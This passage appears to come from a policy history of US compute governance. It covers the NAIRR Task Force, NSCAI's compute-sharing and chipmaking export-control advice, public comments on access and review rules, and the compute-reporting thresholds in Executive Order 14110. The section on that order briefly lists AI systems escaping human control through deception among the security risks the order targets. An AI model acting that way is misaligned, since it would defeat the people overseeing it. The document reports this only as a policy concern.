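The same is true of the rest of Division E, most of which forms the U.S. Code chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. Congress listed access to computing resources among the activities of the national AI initiative and asked the coordinating committee to plan for the necessary computing facilities. Congress also allowed the new research institutes to provide or arrange computing for their own projects. The Energy Department had to make supercomputers at its national laboratories available and upgrade them for AI. The NSF had to ensure adequate access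 to research infrastructure, which could include new computing resources or commercial cloud services.

Congress did not use the division to order a count of the machines that agencies, universities or companies already had, or to require companies to disclose how much compute they used. The regular reports it required from the coordinating committee covered budgets. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, could support research on measurement and standards for AI chips and hardware, but those standards were voluntary, as was the risk management framework that Congress ordered from NIST. AGORA, an online database of AI laws, classifies the *National AI Initiative Act* (2021) as applying mainly to government.

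Congress authorised about $4.8 billion over five years for the NSF's AI research and education, and smaller sums for the Energy Department, NIST and the weather and oceans agency NOAA. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law. Congress authorised no money specifically for the task force or for NAIRR, but the NSF could use the clause on research infrastructure to pay for academic computing before Congress had approved a permanent resource.

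### What the task force could and could not do

The task force was a federal advisory committee, so its role was to advise Congress and the President. It could ask agencies, universities and companies what researchers needed, estimate how much compute would meet those needs, and recommend a budget, an operator and rules for users. The requirement for measures of success also gave it a reason to choose a unit of compute, but no reason to prefer a particular one.

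The task force had no power to buy machines or give anyone time on them. Congress told it to consult private industry but did not require companies to answer, so the task force could not compile an inventory of private compute. It also could not bind the agencies whose officials sat on it. If it had recommended that companies report large training runs, someone else would have had to find the legal authority to require the reports.

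The task force was also temporary. It had to close 90 days after submitting its final report and hand its records to the National Archives. It submitted the report in January 2023, so it had to close by about the end of April, six months before President Biden signed the order on reporting large training runs. The committee could no longer advise the drafters of that order, but its work could still reach them through its published reports, its former members or the agencies that had taken part.

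The task force's recommendations still needed an act of Congress. Its request for $2.6 billion, which FedScoop reported in *National AI Task Force seeks $2.6B from Congress for research and development*, did not commit anyone to pay. In the findings of H.R. 2385, a later bill to establish the resource, the sponsors noted that the task force had "recommended the establishment" of NAIRR. A revised text of that bill from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 22 June, still takes its definition of NAIRR from section 5106 of the 2020 statute.

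## The National Security Commission on AI: sharing compute at home, restricting chips abroad

Section 5106 closely follows a proposal to share compute with US researchers, which the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published in March 2020, about two months before the first bills. Later that year the commission also advised the government to prevent China from obtaining the machines used to make advanced chips, in order to limit a rival's ability to produce compute.

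### The commission and its members

Congress created the commission in 2018, in that year's defence authorization act. NSCAI's *Final Report* describes the commission's task as recommending ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" and related technologies for national security. Congress also told the commissioners to consider "appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology". They could advise the President and Congress but had no power to spend money or make rules.

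Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chairman. Four of the other thirteen members held senior jobs at companies that sell cloud computing. Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud business, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's, and Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft. The rest included former officials, investors and heads of research institutes. One of them, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET, the Georgetown centre that later surveyed researchers about compute. José-Marie Griffiths, who led Dakota State University, was the only university head.

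The commission's final report was due in March 2021, but its members decided to publish recommendations every quarter in 2020. Congress was already working on the next year's budgets and defence act, and the members wanted to influence them.

### From a pilot to a national infrastructure

NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) described a growing divide between the "haves" in companies and the "have nots" in universities. The commissioners put the cost of computing for a leading model at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, the same range as in the universities' letter. In their view, this cost kept out all but the richest institutions and pushed American research towards applied work with a commercial market. They also blamed a lack of open data and of people who knew how to use large machines.

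The commission asked Congress for $25 million for the first year of a five-year pilot of a National AI Research Resource. The money would pay for staff and cloud services, and partnerships with companies would avoid the "high start-up costs of a government-run data center". At the prices Khandelwal and colleagues reported four years later, $25 million would have bought about 1,000 A100 GPUs, with nothing left for staff or electricity.

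The pilot was a small part of the commission's plans for research. In the same memo, the commission requested about $1 billion in additional funding for non-defence AI research in the 2021 fiscal year, forty times the amount for the pilot. The commissioners noted that in 2018 the NSF had funded $165 million of core AI research and turned down another $185 million of highly rated proposals. They gave research grants a higher priority than computing resources, as did the researchers CSET later surveyed.

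A task force led by the NSF and the White House science office would have 180 days to write a roadmap for the resource. The roadmap would cover ownership, governance, capabilities and "sustainment", meaning how to pay for the resource over time. Section 5106 covers all four subjects, and the seven capabilities Congress listed there, including a web portal, match the commission's almost item for item. The legal definition of the resource also follows the memo and uses its phrase "AI-ready".

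Stanford and its partner universities had asked for a task force first, and the commissioners cited their campaign in a footnote as "a similar proposal". But the law's text is much closer to the memo than to the universities' letter, so the drafters probably worked from the memo. If the phrase "AI-ready" did start with Gil and Selman, it seems to have reached Congress through the commission.

The commissioners returned to shared facilities in NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published in October. They proposed test sites where universities and companies could try out AI systems in particular fields, and a programme to maintain public data sets. They also wanted a network for researchers in the defence and intelligence agencies, separate from the system planned mainly for universities. Its users would log in to shared stores of data, trained models and software,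 and have computing resources and test ranges.

Congress had passed section 5106 by the time the commission finished its final report in March 2021. In the report's eleventh chapter, *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the commissioners proposed a broader National AI Research Infrastructure, which would offer testing facilities as well as compute and data. They also shifted their argument from cost to the concentration of AI development. Fewer organisations, in fewer places, were developing AI in fewer ways, which they saw as a threat to American competitiveness.

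Some of their evidence bears directly on compute. They cited Ahmed and Wahed on the difficulty that less prestigious universities and start-ups had in paying for it, and a study of AI papers which found that company research covered a narrower range of subjects than the field as a whole. Other evidence is less relevant to shared computing. Five coastal cities accounted for more than 90% of the growth in "innovation sector" jobs between 2005 and 2017, but companies choose their locations for many reasons, and free computing for academics would not change most of those reasons.

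Federal spending on non-defence AI research was just under $1 billion in fiscal 2020. The commission wanted it to double every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026, close to the government's spending on biomedical research. The commissioners also asked companies to put $1 billion over five years into a non-profit organisation for AI research and training.

### The case for controlling chipmaking equipment

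The commission's first memo had also recommended more federal spending on microelectronics research and a national strategy for the field. The commission made the case for export controls later in 2020, in its *Second Quarter Recommendations*. The commissioners divided AI into hardware, algorithms and data, and asked where export controls could work. They considered algorithms a poor target because many were open source and all kept changing. They thought controls on some sensitive data sets might be possible later. They considered hardware the best target because AI needed more and more of it, and only a few firms could make the equipment for producing advanced chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes much the same argument about compute, four years later.

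The commissioners preferred to restrict chipmaking equipment rather than chips. They thought controls on general-purpose chips would fail unless every country that made such chips joined in, and that until then American firms would lose sales for little benefit. They left open the possibility of tighter controls on specialised AI chips.

The most important equipment is for lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The industry names chip generations by a size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which are necessary for chips at 7 nanometres and below. They cost about $120 million each and weigh 180 tons, which makes them hard to copy or steal. An older type, ArF immersion, is necessary for chips between 7 and 45 nanometres. ASML had 88% of that market and Nikon of Japan had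 the rest.

The commissioners therefore recommended that the United States work with the Netherlands and Japan to stop sales of both types of machine to China. China had no significant production below 14 nanometres, and in 2016 it had spent over $200 billion on imported semiconductors, more than on any other import. Without the machines, it would have to keep buying advanced chips from American and allied firms. The commissioners acknowledged that their plan would not in itself stop China from getting such chips, but they wanted to preserve a dependence that Washington could use later.

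They also wanted the government to adopt the goal of staying two generations ahead of China in chip manufacturing, through a mix of controls and research spending. When the final report came out, Work said that the United States already had a two-generation lead. But much of the production was in Taiwan, and in remarks that the consultancy WestExec reproduced, he warned that the United States was "110 miles away" from falling two generations behind, referring to the distance between Taiwan and mainland China. Controls on China would not protect a lead that depended on factories in Taiwan, which was one reason to want more factories in the United States.

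In the fourteenth chapter of its final report, NSCAI recommended that all three governments adopt a "presumptive denial" of licences to sell the equipment to China, meaning that officials would refuse a licence unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise. The proposal covered equipment for chips at 16 nanometres and below. The earlier memo had set the threshold at 45 nanometres but named the same two types of machine. At the time of the final report, only EUV sales faced restrictions. According to van Gerven, in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, the Dutch government had declined in 2019 to renew ASML's licence to export EUV machines, after American pressure.

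The commissioners proposed lighter rules for the chips. They recommended controls on particular uses, with reporting requirements, to keep high-end American AI chips from contributing to human rights abuses. The 2023 reporting rules are only loosely similar, because they were based on the size of a developer's own training run, while the commissioners' recommendation concerned what foreign buyers did with exported chips.

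### Supplying and denying the same input

The case for a research resource and the case for chip controls both rest on the premise that progress in AI depends on large amounts of compute. In the second memo, the commissioners supported this premise and argued for export controls using OpenAI's analysis of the growth in the largest training runs, which Crumpler had already used to argue for public spending on university computing. If compute is scarce and valuable, a government can gain by giving its own researchers more of it or by making it harder for a rival to produce.

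The commissioners did not regard restricting chips abroad as a substitute for investing at home. They expected controls only to slow competitors, so the United States would still need to invest to stay ahead. *Technology Protection* (2021), the more detailed version of the fourteenth chapter of NSCAI's final report, proposed an executive order with the principle that controls "will not supplant investment and innovation".

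They also wanted the government to plan export controls and public funding together, since controls cost American and allied companies sales and public money could make up some of the loss. The second memo proposed tax credits or subsidies for American firms that bought Dutch and Japanese lithography machines, so that ASML and Nikon could replace the Chinese customers they lost.

However, this pairing was between chip controls and help for the chip industry. The research resource was in a different memo, among the proposals for research funding, and the commissioners wrote that each part of their memos could "stand alone". They did not make either policy depend on the other, so Congress could have created the resource whether or not the Commerce Department restricted chip exports.

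The commission also measured compute differently in the two cases. It made its request for a research resource in dollars and set the threshold for chipmaking equipment in nanometres, which describe the chips a machine can make. An official could not tell from either unit how much compute a developer had used to train a model.

One of the commissioners' guiding principles, that talent "remains the most important driver of progress" in AI, weakened the premise shared by both policies. If talent matters most, compute policy of either kind has a limited effect, though this is a better argument against relying on the research resource than against export controls. The commissioners chose to control hardware because it was possible to control, so it could still be the best target even if talent mattered more.

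The other weakness is that a country cut off from a product may learn to make its own. In 2019 the United States barred the Chinese company Huawei from using the Android operating system on its phones, and Huawei sped up work on a replacement. By January 2020 a Huawei official said the company would not go back to Android even if it could. The commissioners cited this case, and their test for any new control included estimating how long a competitor would need to develop an alternative. They thought competitors would need a long time to develop their own lithography machines because the machines are so complex.

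### Objections to the advice and the advisers

In May 2020 the commission asked for public comments. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2020), which all work on risks from AI, replied together in September with *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*. They agreed that the United States should invest in AI and try to keep its lead, but warned that a race with China could lead governments to use unsafe systems or start a conflict by accident.

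The three organisations accepted that the United States sometimes had to limit foreign access to its technology, but argued that walls "too high or wide" would harm its competitiveness and freedoms. They suggested that new staff at the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the President, could weigh the costs and benefits of the commission's recommendations on trade controls. The commission had already warned against broad controls on AI, so the two sides differed mainly over who should check the costs. The commission wanted technical advisers to review new rules for the Commerce Department, while the three organisations wanted a wider assessment from the White House.

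Most of their other proposals were about safety. They asked for more funding for safety research, safety standards in military purchasing, and talks with rivals as well as allies. They also raised the issue of greenhouse gas emissions from AI's heavy use of computing.

The commission's membership is also open to objection, because executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were advising Congress to spend public money on cloud computing, which their companies sell. The commissioners' first memo favoured cloud suppliers over public machines, since it described a "cloud architecture" and gave avoiding a government data centre as an advantage. Moore, a Google executive, then joined the NAIRR Task Force and so advised on the resource a second time.

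The commission cited cost as its reason for using companies, which is reasonable for a small pilot. The universities had also suggested renting from cloud companies, and the commissioners let the task force choose between a single cloud and a federation of several resources. The final report also complains at length about the dominance of large technology companies, some of which employed commissioners. These points make it unlikely that the members invented the resource to sell cloud services, but the conflict of interest remains, because a company can benefit from a policy it didn't propose. Any effect on the law was limited, because Congress left the choice between public and rented machines to the task force.

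### What the government adopted

Congress enacted several of the recommendations on compute, but it was more willing to order a plan or subsidise factories than to pay for academic computing.

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A task force to plan the research resource | Congress created it in January 2021, with eighteen months to report instead of 180 days |
| $25 million for the first year of a pilot | Congress left this out of the 2021 act |
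| $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by fiscal 2026 | Congress did not adopt the target |
| Support for American chip factories through the CHIPS for America Act | Congress authorised the main programmes in the same defence act as section 5106 and funded them in August 2022, with a 25% tax credit |
| Denial of licences for advanced chipmaking equipment bound for China | The Commerce Department restricted equipment by regulation in October 2022 |

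Members of Congress introduced the CHIPS bill in June 2020, and the commissioners endorsed it because it included some of their earlier proposals on hardware. Companies and defence officials were also pressing for more domestic chip production, so many people share the credit for the law.

The export rules went further than the commission had advised. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, explained in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that the October 2022 rules covered advanced AI chips and the computers that contained them, as well as chipmaking equipment. In *Export Control Loopholes*, his testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) wrote that he had helped to develop export controls at the commission, the State Department and the White House.

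## Who may use public compute: the consultation and the access rules

A shared research computer needs rules about who can log in, how much time each project gets and what people may do with it. Congress left most of these decisions to the NAIRR Task Force, which asked the public for advice twice before making them.

### The two requests for comment

OSTP and the NSF issued the first request for information on 23 July 2021 and, after an extension, closed it on 1 October. They asked which options the task force should consider for each item that Congress required in the plan, which services should come first, and how the resource could encourage ethical research. OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021) contains 84 responses. The task force considered only the first ten pages of each. Respondents included universities, national laboratories, civil liberties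 groups and CSET, as well as Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and NVIDIA, all potential suppliers to the resource.

The task force published an interim report in May 2022, and OSTP and the NSF invited comments on it from 25 May to 30 June. In *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022), they counted 23 responses in the introduction but listed 24 in the table of contents. None of the five companies replied this time, but IBM did.

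Some respondents cared more about data than compute. Accenture, a consultancy, wanted data sharing to be the main purpose of the resource, since the national laboratories already offered researchers advanced computers. A few respondents wanted the government to measure compute or to review large requests for it, which makes their replies relevant to the later reporting rules.

### Measuring and reviewing large projects

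Anthropic, an AI company founded in early 2021, replied in both rounds. In its first reply, it wrote that shared infrastructure would let the government "measure and monitor progress" in AI. Researchers who wanted a lot of compute would have to describe their projects, which would show officials where the field was heading and what to fund. The company cited a paper on government monitoring of AI by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark. This kind of monitoring would miss companies that train models on their own machines and never apply for public compute.

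Anthropic also said that it had several GPUs for each researcher, while academic laboratories sometimes had several researchers for each GPU. It proposed giving researchers credits for American cloud services or Energy Department supercomputers, and creating a separate review track for a handful of very large projects.

In 2022 Anthropic asked for a much bigger resource, with about 100,000 GPUs at a cost of roughly $4 billion over three years. The task force later requested $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic's plan would give most of the capacity to ordinary academic projects and about 30% to a few attempts to build systems on the scale of industry's. Anthropic wanted these larger projects to undergo "enhanced review" of their possible effects on society. Reviewers might also consider whether the researchers planned to share the finished system so that others could study it.

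If the GPUs were A100s running at 30% of their peak speed, the whole cluster would take about four months to reach 10^26 operations, the size at which the October 2023 order later required companies to report their projects. Anthropic was therefore asking for a review of academic projects not far below that size.

In 2022, Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, made a more technical proposal with Andrew Critch and Krystal Jackson, which they called "compute accounting". The resource would combine many kinds of machine, so its managers would need a common way to track use, much as companies need shared rules for their financial accounts. The four chose FLOP as the unit because it converts easily between machines, at least to within a factor of ten.

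They also borrowed the accounting idea of materiality, by which small sums need less explanation than large ones. Users who consumed a lot of compute would have to provide more documentation, and the managers would regularly audit them. Managers could use the same records to estimate the risk of misuse, on the assumption that larger models are generally riskier, and to calculate how much compute went to researchers from underserved groups.

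Sheehan and his colleagues hoped that companies and universities would copy the method once the government had developed it with NIST and industry. Their proposal already had the main parts of a compute threshold, since it would have counted operations and required more of the largest users. However, companies would have adopted it voluntarily, and only users of the public resource would have faced the audits.

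In another reply in 2022, Yonadav Shavit, Divyansh Kaushik, Zachary Lipton, Samuel Bowman and Kira Goldner argued that the task force had overlooked "data work", the paid labour of people who rate a model's answers or show it how to behave. Large companies bought this labour in bulk, which academics could not do. The five researchers wanted the resource to negotiate central contracts and buy only from suppliers that met ethical standards, which NIST would help to write. They expected these standards to spread to the rest of the industry. Sheehan and his colleagues also relied on the government attaching conditions to something it pays for in the hope that others will follow.

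### Structured access to trained models

The most detailed argument for linking compute to scrutiny came from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) made one proposal about access to models and another about access to compute.

The first rests on a prediction that researchers would increasingly work with models they had not trained themselves, and that companies would stop letting others download their models because they wanted to protect their revenue and prevent misuse. Companies would instead offer an application programming interface (API), through which a researcher's program sends text to a model on the company's computers and receives the output. A university with plenty of compute could still be unable to study the most important models.

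Studying a finished model is also far cheaper than training one. Heim and Anderljung estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 probably used fewer than 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each, with outputs of similar length. That is at most about 400,000 tokens, which would cost $24 at OpenAI's price of six cents per thousand. They estimated that training PaLM, a Google language model, cost $9 million to $23 million, enough for at least 375,000 such studies.

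Heim and Anderljung wanted the resource to run a platform that would host some models itself and connect users to others on their developers' machines. Researchers could use their compute allocations on either kind. Heim and Anderljung presented the platform as an addition to compute and data, but under a fixed budget it would replace some raw compute, because credits used to query a model cannot also be used for training.

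The platform would also limit misuse. Most models would be easy to access, but researchers would have to apply for those with high potential for misuse, and staff would watch for suspicious activity, such as someone generating large amounts of political content. Academics who trained models on public machines could share them through the platform without publishing the model files.

Heim and Anderljung expected companies to be the hardest to persuade. They suggested paying developers, offering strong security for their intellectual property, and starting with academics' own models to show that the platform worked. They also wanted the platform to support research on the inner workings of models, but companies decide what their APIs reveal, and a company worried about copying has good reason to withhold those details.

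In testimony to Congress, Clark said that using industry's systems for the public benefit was a "necessary but not sufficient" response to the cost of AI research. He said Anthropic gave outside researchers free or subsidised access, but mostly to those working on safety and reliability. A company that decides who gets access also influences which questions researchers can study, so structured access does not replace machines on which academics can build their own models.

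### Review that grows with compute

Heim and Anderljung proposed, second, that projects face more scrutiny the more compute they used. They based this on scaling laws, which link compute to model performance, and argued that a more capable model can do more good or harm. Data also matters, but researchers had no agreed measure of its quality.

Officials could instead judge projects by their intended use, and Heim and Anderljung supported stricter rules for fields such as health care. They doubted this would be enough, because people can use an AI system in ways its developers never intended, such as using a drug discovery tool to design toxic substances.

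Under their scheme, applicants for a little compute would describe their project and sign a code of conduct, and staff would make spot checks. The largest projects would have to follow NIST's risk management framework, go through a longer review, and accept rules on how the researchers could publish or use the model. The resource might also require outside audits or "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

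They suggested setting the thresholds as a fraction of the compute used to train the most advanced models, probably in FLOP. Thresholds would differ between fields, since a leading protein-folding model needs much less compute than a leading language model. Because the thresholds would rise as the largest training runs grew, review would stay focused on the most advanced projects, but a model that qualified for review one year might not qualify the next, even though it was just as dangerous.

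### The objection that the plan would help large technology companies

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research organisations that study the social effects of technology, replied to the first request with *Democratize AI?* (2021), which told the task force to reconsider the whole idea. Their main argument was that no institution independent of the large technology companies could provide enough compute in the short or medium term. They said the government would have to rent it from those companies, so the project would give more money and power to the companies whose power it was meant to reduce.

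They pointed out that supporters of the resource had almost conceded this. NSCAI had presented avoiding a government data centre as an advantage, and Etchemendy had told *Science* that building something like a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would soon be obsolete. Researchers also depend on the companies for software as well as machines.

Second, they argued that companies had already drawn computer science towards methods that need huge amounts of data and compute, and that by building a national resource the government would encourage those methods as if they were the whole field. Lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community groups had done important work on the harms of AI without a cluster. AI Now Institute and Data & Society wanted the money to go to scholarships, fellowships for social scientists in federal agencies, and public consultations. They also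 raised the environmental damage from training large models and asked for a pause until the government had solved the privacy problems of sharing its data. FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech* reported the call for a pause.

The claim about dependence on cloud companies was too strong, because universities and national laboratories already ran large public machines. One member of the NAIRR Task Force, Dan Stanzione, directed the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The task force's final plan proposed a mix of providers from universities, national laboratories and the private sector. Cloud companies could still take part, and their share of the money would depend on which providers the agencies chose.

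The subsidy would also have been small for the companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft spent over $124 billion on capital investment in 2021, according to Anthropic's second reply, though this includes offices and warehouses. If the entire $2.6 billion had gone to these three, they would have received about $430 million a year, or 0.35% of their 2021 capital investment. The small share weakens the complaint about money more than the complaint about dependence, because a researcher who learns one company's tools may keep using them whatever the size of the contract.

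The argument about research priorities is stronger. The task force counted people who study the social side of AI among the intended users, and it wanted advocacy groups to be able to use the resource for testing and evaluation. The resource would offer them compute, data and training, but many of them need money for salaries. In CSET's survey, far more respondents would have spent extra money on people than on compute, which supports the critics.

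Without public compute, however, academics who need large machines would still depend on companies, a dependence that AI Now Institute and Data & Society themselves described. Their alternative would reduce it only if much of the field moved to research that needs less compute. The two groups would have welcomed that change, but supporters of the resource thought it would leave the most powerful systems entirely in private hands. The dispute continued after the pilot opened, when Sarah Myers West of AI Now told Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) that she was sceptical of its goals.

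### Eligible users

Supporters of the resource disagreed about whether companies should be able to use it. Stanford HAI's *Feedback on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Task Force's Interim Report* (2022) proposed limiting access to researchers at American universities and colleges for the first three years. The task force was considering admitting start-ups, as well as other private researchers if their work was in the "public interest". Stanford HAI (2022) warned that the resource might be unable to decide which projects met that test, and suggested that other agencies could lend small companies money for computing. The Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank, had wanted to include companies from the start. It suggested giving eligible firms vouchers for compute time, separate from the competition for academics.

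The task force chose broad access with some filters. The main users had to be in the United States and belong to one of these groups:

- universities and colleges, including their students;
- non-profit organisations;
- federal agencies and federally funded research centres;
- state, local and tribal agencies;
- start-ups and small businesses with a federal research grant, for example from the Small Business Innovation Research programme.

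The grant requirement partly addresses Stanford's objection, because another agency would already have judged the company's research. But other private researchers could have limited access for work in the public interest, so the test that worried Stanford still applied to them. The task force gave academics priority and asked for particular attention to underserved communities.

### How much each project could use

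The NAIRR Task Force planned to distribute compute as credits. Federal agencies would give some to researchers, for instance as part of a grant. A separate organisation, the operating entity, would run the resource day to day and award the rest.

A small request worth about $1,000, enough for a class of students for a term, would need only a simple form, and the operating entity's staff would answer within two weeks. Panels of experts would meet every quarter to review larger requests. These applicants would have to describe their research and its funding and estimate the compute they needed. The panel could accept, reject or cut the request, or send the applicant to a different machine. If there was spare capacity, the operating entity could also sell time to users who wanted more than their allocation or did not qualify for free access.

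Larger requests therefore faced more scrutiny, as Heim and Anderljung had wanted, but the reason was the scarcity of public compute. A panel needs better evidence before it gives one project time that many others could use. The task force did not link the extra review to the danger of the model. It also planned to base the value of credits on the cost of computing time or storage, so two projects with equal credits could perform very different numbers of operations on different chips.

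### Ethics review and the public registry

In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force called for an ethics review of all research on the system. Under the final plan, the operating entity and a new Ethics Advisory Board would write criteria for judging proposals, focusing on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Russell Wald of Stanford HAI, which had proposed such a board, said he was most pleased that the report endorsed the idea.

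The board would have six to eight members and would have to meet only twice a year. It could advise on policy and hear complaints, but it could hardly read every proposal, so the quality of review would depend on the operating entity's staff. AI Now Institute and Data & Society had asked for reviewers with independence, authority and enough resources to monitor projects after approving them. All users would also have to complete training in privacy and civil rights and renew it every year.

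The operating entity would publish a registry of projects with the researchers' names and institutions, the data they used, their questions and methods, and what they expected to produce and when. The task force did not list the amount of compute among its examples of what to publish.

The task force also wanted researchers to share their results. Software and other products made with federal money would be open source, with exceptions for protected data and for small businesses. Users could download models from a repository without spending credits. Heim and Anderljung had warned that publishing some models could help people misuse them, but the task force listed no exception for that risk.

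### The open and secure zones

The task force planned two zones with different security rules. In NAIRR-Open, users would reach all the machines with a single login, under rules like those of existing academic networks. NAIRR-Secure would handle sensitive information, such as medical records and confidential government data, and would have stricter controls and a specialised provider to monitor them.

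Both zones came under the Five Safes, a framework for letting researchers work with data that could harm someone if it leaked:

- **Safe projects:** reviewers approve the research.
- **Safe people:** users sign security agreements and complete training, and staff monitor their access.
- **Safe settings:** a central platform enforces the security rules.
- **Safe data:** managers protect the data against theft and against attempts to identify the people in it.
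- **Safe outputs:** staff check what leaves the system.

This framework is mainly meant to protect information from careless or dishonest users. The zone depends on how sensitive the data is, so a student with a small model and hospital records would need the secure zone. A team training a very large model on public text could apparently work in the open one.

### Comparison with screening a private developer

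In June 2023 Anthropic (2023) proposed that companies training models on their own or rented machines register large training runs in advance with their national government, which would keep the details confidential. Like the access rules, the proposal would require people to describe a project before they use the compute. The table compares it with Heim and Anderljung's tiers and the task force's plan.

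| | Heim and Anderljung, 2022 | NAIRR Task Force, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Users of the public resource | Users of the public resource | Private developers |
| Why large projects face more scrutiny | Risk from capable models | Fair use of scarce compute | Risk from capable models |
| What they disclose | Planned use, with audits for the largest projects | Research plan, funding and expected compute | Details of the model and computing infrastructure |
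| Who sees it | Managers of the resource | Reviewers, with a public summary | The government, in confidence |

The operator of a public machine has an easier job than a regulator. It can refuse a request without any new legal power, since nobody is entitled to the compute, and it can measure what each user consumes. To get the same information from a company, a government needs a new law or existing legal authority, and would usually rely on the company's own estimate.

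Its control ends, however, when the research leaves the system. AI Now Institute and Data & Society warned that companies could take models trained on the resource and use them commercially in ways the reviewers had not considered. A rule that applies to developers wherever they train could cover such a company, but only if the company's own training run was large enough to meet the rule's threshold.

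## Compute in the October 2023 executive order and the laws that followed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, nine months after the task force published its plan. The order directed the NSF to open a pilot of the research resource and the Commerce Department to collect reports on the largest training runs and computing clusters. California's legislature then twice combined a public cluster and a compute threshold in a single bill, while New York pursued them separately.

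### Two instructions in one order

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's official text in the Federal Register, covers the pilot in section 5, on innovation and competition, and the reports in section 4, on safety and security. The order gave both agencies 90 days to act.

Section 5.2 required the NSF to bring together machines, data, models and training materials from federal agencies and companies, and to test ways of governing them and giving researchers access. The order did not specify an amount of compute or a budget. It based the design on the existing plan by requiring the pilot to be "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force". Agencies that the NSF picked had 45 days to tell it which of their resources it could use, with technical details and the risks of including them.

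Under Section 4.2, companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model", or had shown that they intended to, had to keep the government informed about their training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, how they protected the training process and the parameters, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. The term means a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. Owners of large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

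| | Section 5.2: NAIRR pilot | Section 4.2: reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "distributed computational, data, model, and training resources" | "computing power" and "computing capacity" |
| Unit | None | Operations for a training run, operations per second for a cluster |
| Who is covered | Researchers as users, agencies and companies as suppliers | Companies developing large models, and anyone with a large cluster |
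| Responsible agency | NSF | Commerce Department |
| Task force cited | Yes | No |

The 2020 act had not required a count of public or private machines. President Biden ordered a partial count of each in 2023, but the results went to different agencies and he did not ask them to compare figures. Whenever the Commerce Department revised the reporting thresholds, it had to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Of those four, only the Energy Department had a large part in research computing. The order did not require Commerce to consult the NSF.

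In the order, President Biden also warned that dominant firms could use their control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data against smaller rivals, and he encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers. AI Now and Data & Society had similarly objected to relying on cloud companies for the research resource. This part of the order sets no threshold and requires no reporting.

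### What the thresholds covered

Nobody can apply the definition of a dual-use foundation model to a model that does not exist yet, because part of it depends on what the model can do. The President therefore set temporary technical lines, which would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the letter codes for DNA and proteins, with more than 10^23 operations;
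- any cluster in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

The October 2023 executive order counted integer as well as floating-point operations, which stopped developers from avoiding its thresholds by changing the number format. Its general threshold for models, 10^26 operations, was ten times the European Union's 10^25.

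The cluster threshold covered machines that could finish a reportable training run in little more than a month. At the 16-bit speed NVIDIA gives for the A100, a cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would contain about 320,000 of those chips. Running at 30% of its peak, it would take about 39 days to complete 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one and much closer to what a university can do. In Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025), Russell Wald of Stanford HAI said that even the best-resourced universities typically have a few hundred advanced GPUs. Running at 30% of peak, 400 A100s in four-GPU servers would reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in about a month, or 74,000 node-hours, but would need about 85 years to reach the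 general one.

An academic group could therefore have crossed the biological threshold with a generous allocation on a shared computer. ProtT5-XXL, a protein model that a university-led team trained at Oak Ridge, was a project of this type. It is less clear that such a group would have had to report. The duty applied to "companies", a term the order did not define, and a protein model does not fit well with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires broad training data and tens of billions of parameters.

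A separate provision required the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud companies report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department set its own conditions, a model counted only if it took more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer could have avoided being reported by renting a cluster half that size, on which the same run would take about 77 days instead of 39. American developers had to report if they crossed either threshold.

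### How companies were to report

The task went to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had also written the chip export rules. On 26 January 2024, just inside the 90-day limit, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent system, which the Federal Register (2024) published for comment. The steps were:

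1. Every quarter, anyone planning a training run above 10^26 operations, or a large cluster, within the next six months would notify BIS by email.
2. BIS would send questions about the training, the ownership and security of the model's parameters, the results of red-team tests, and other safety matters. The company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one.
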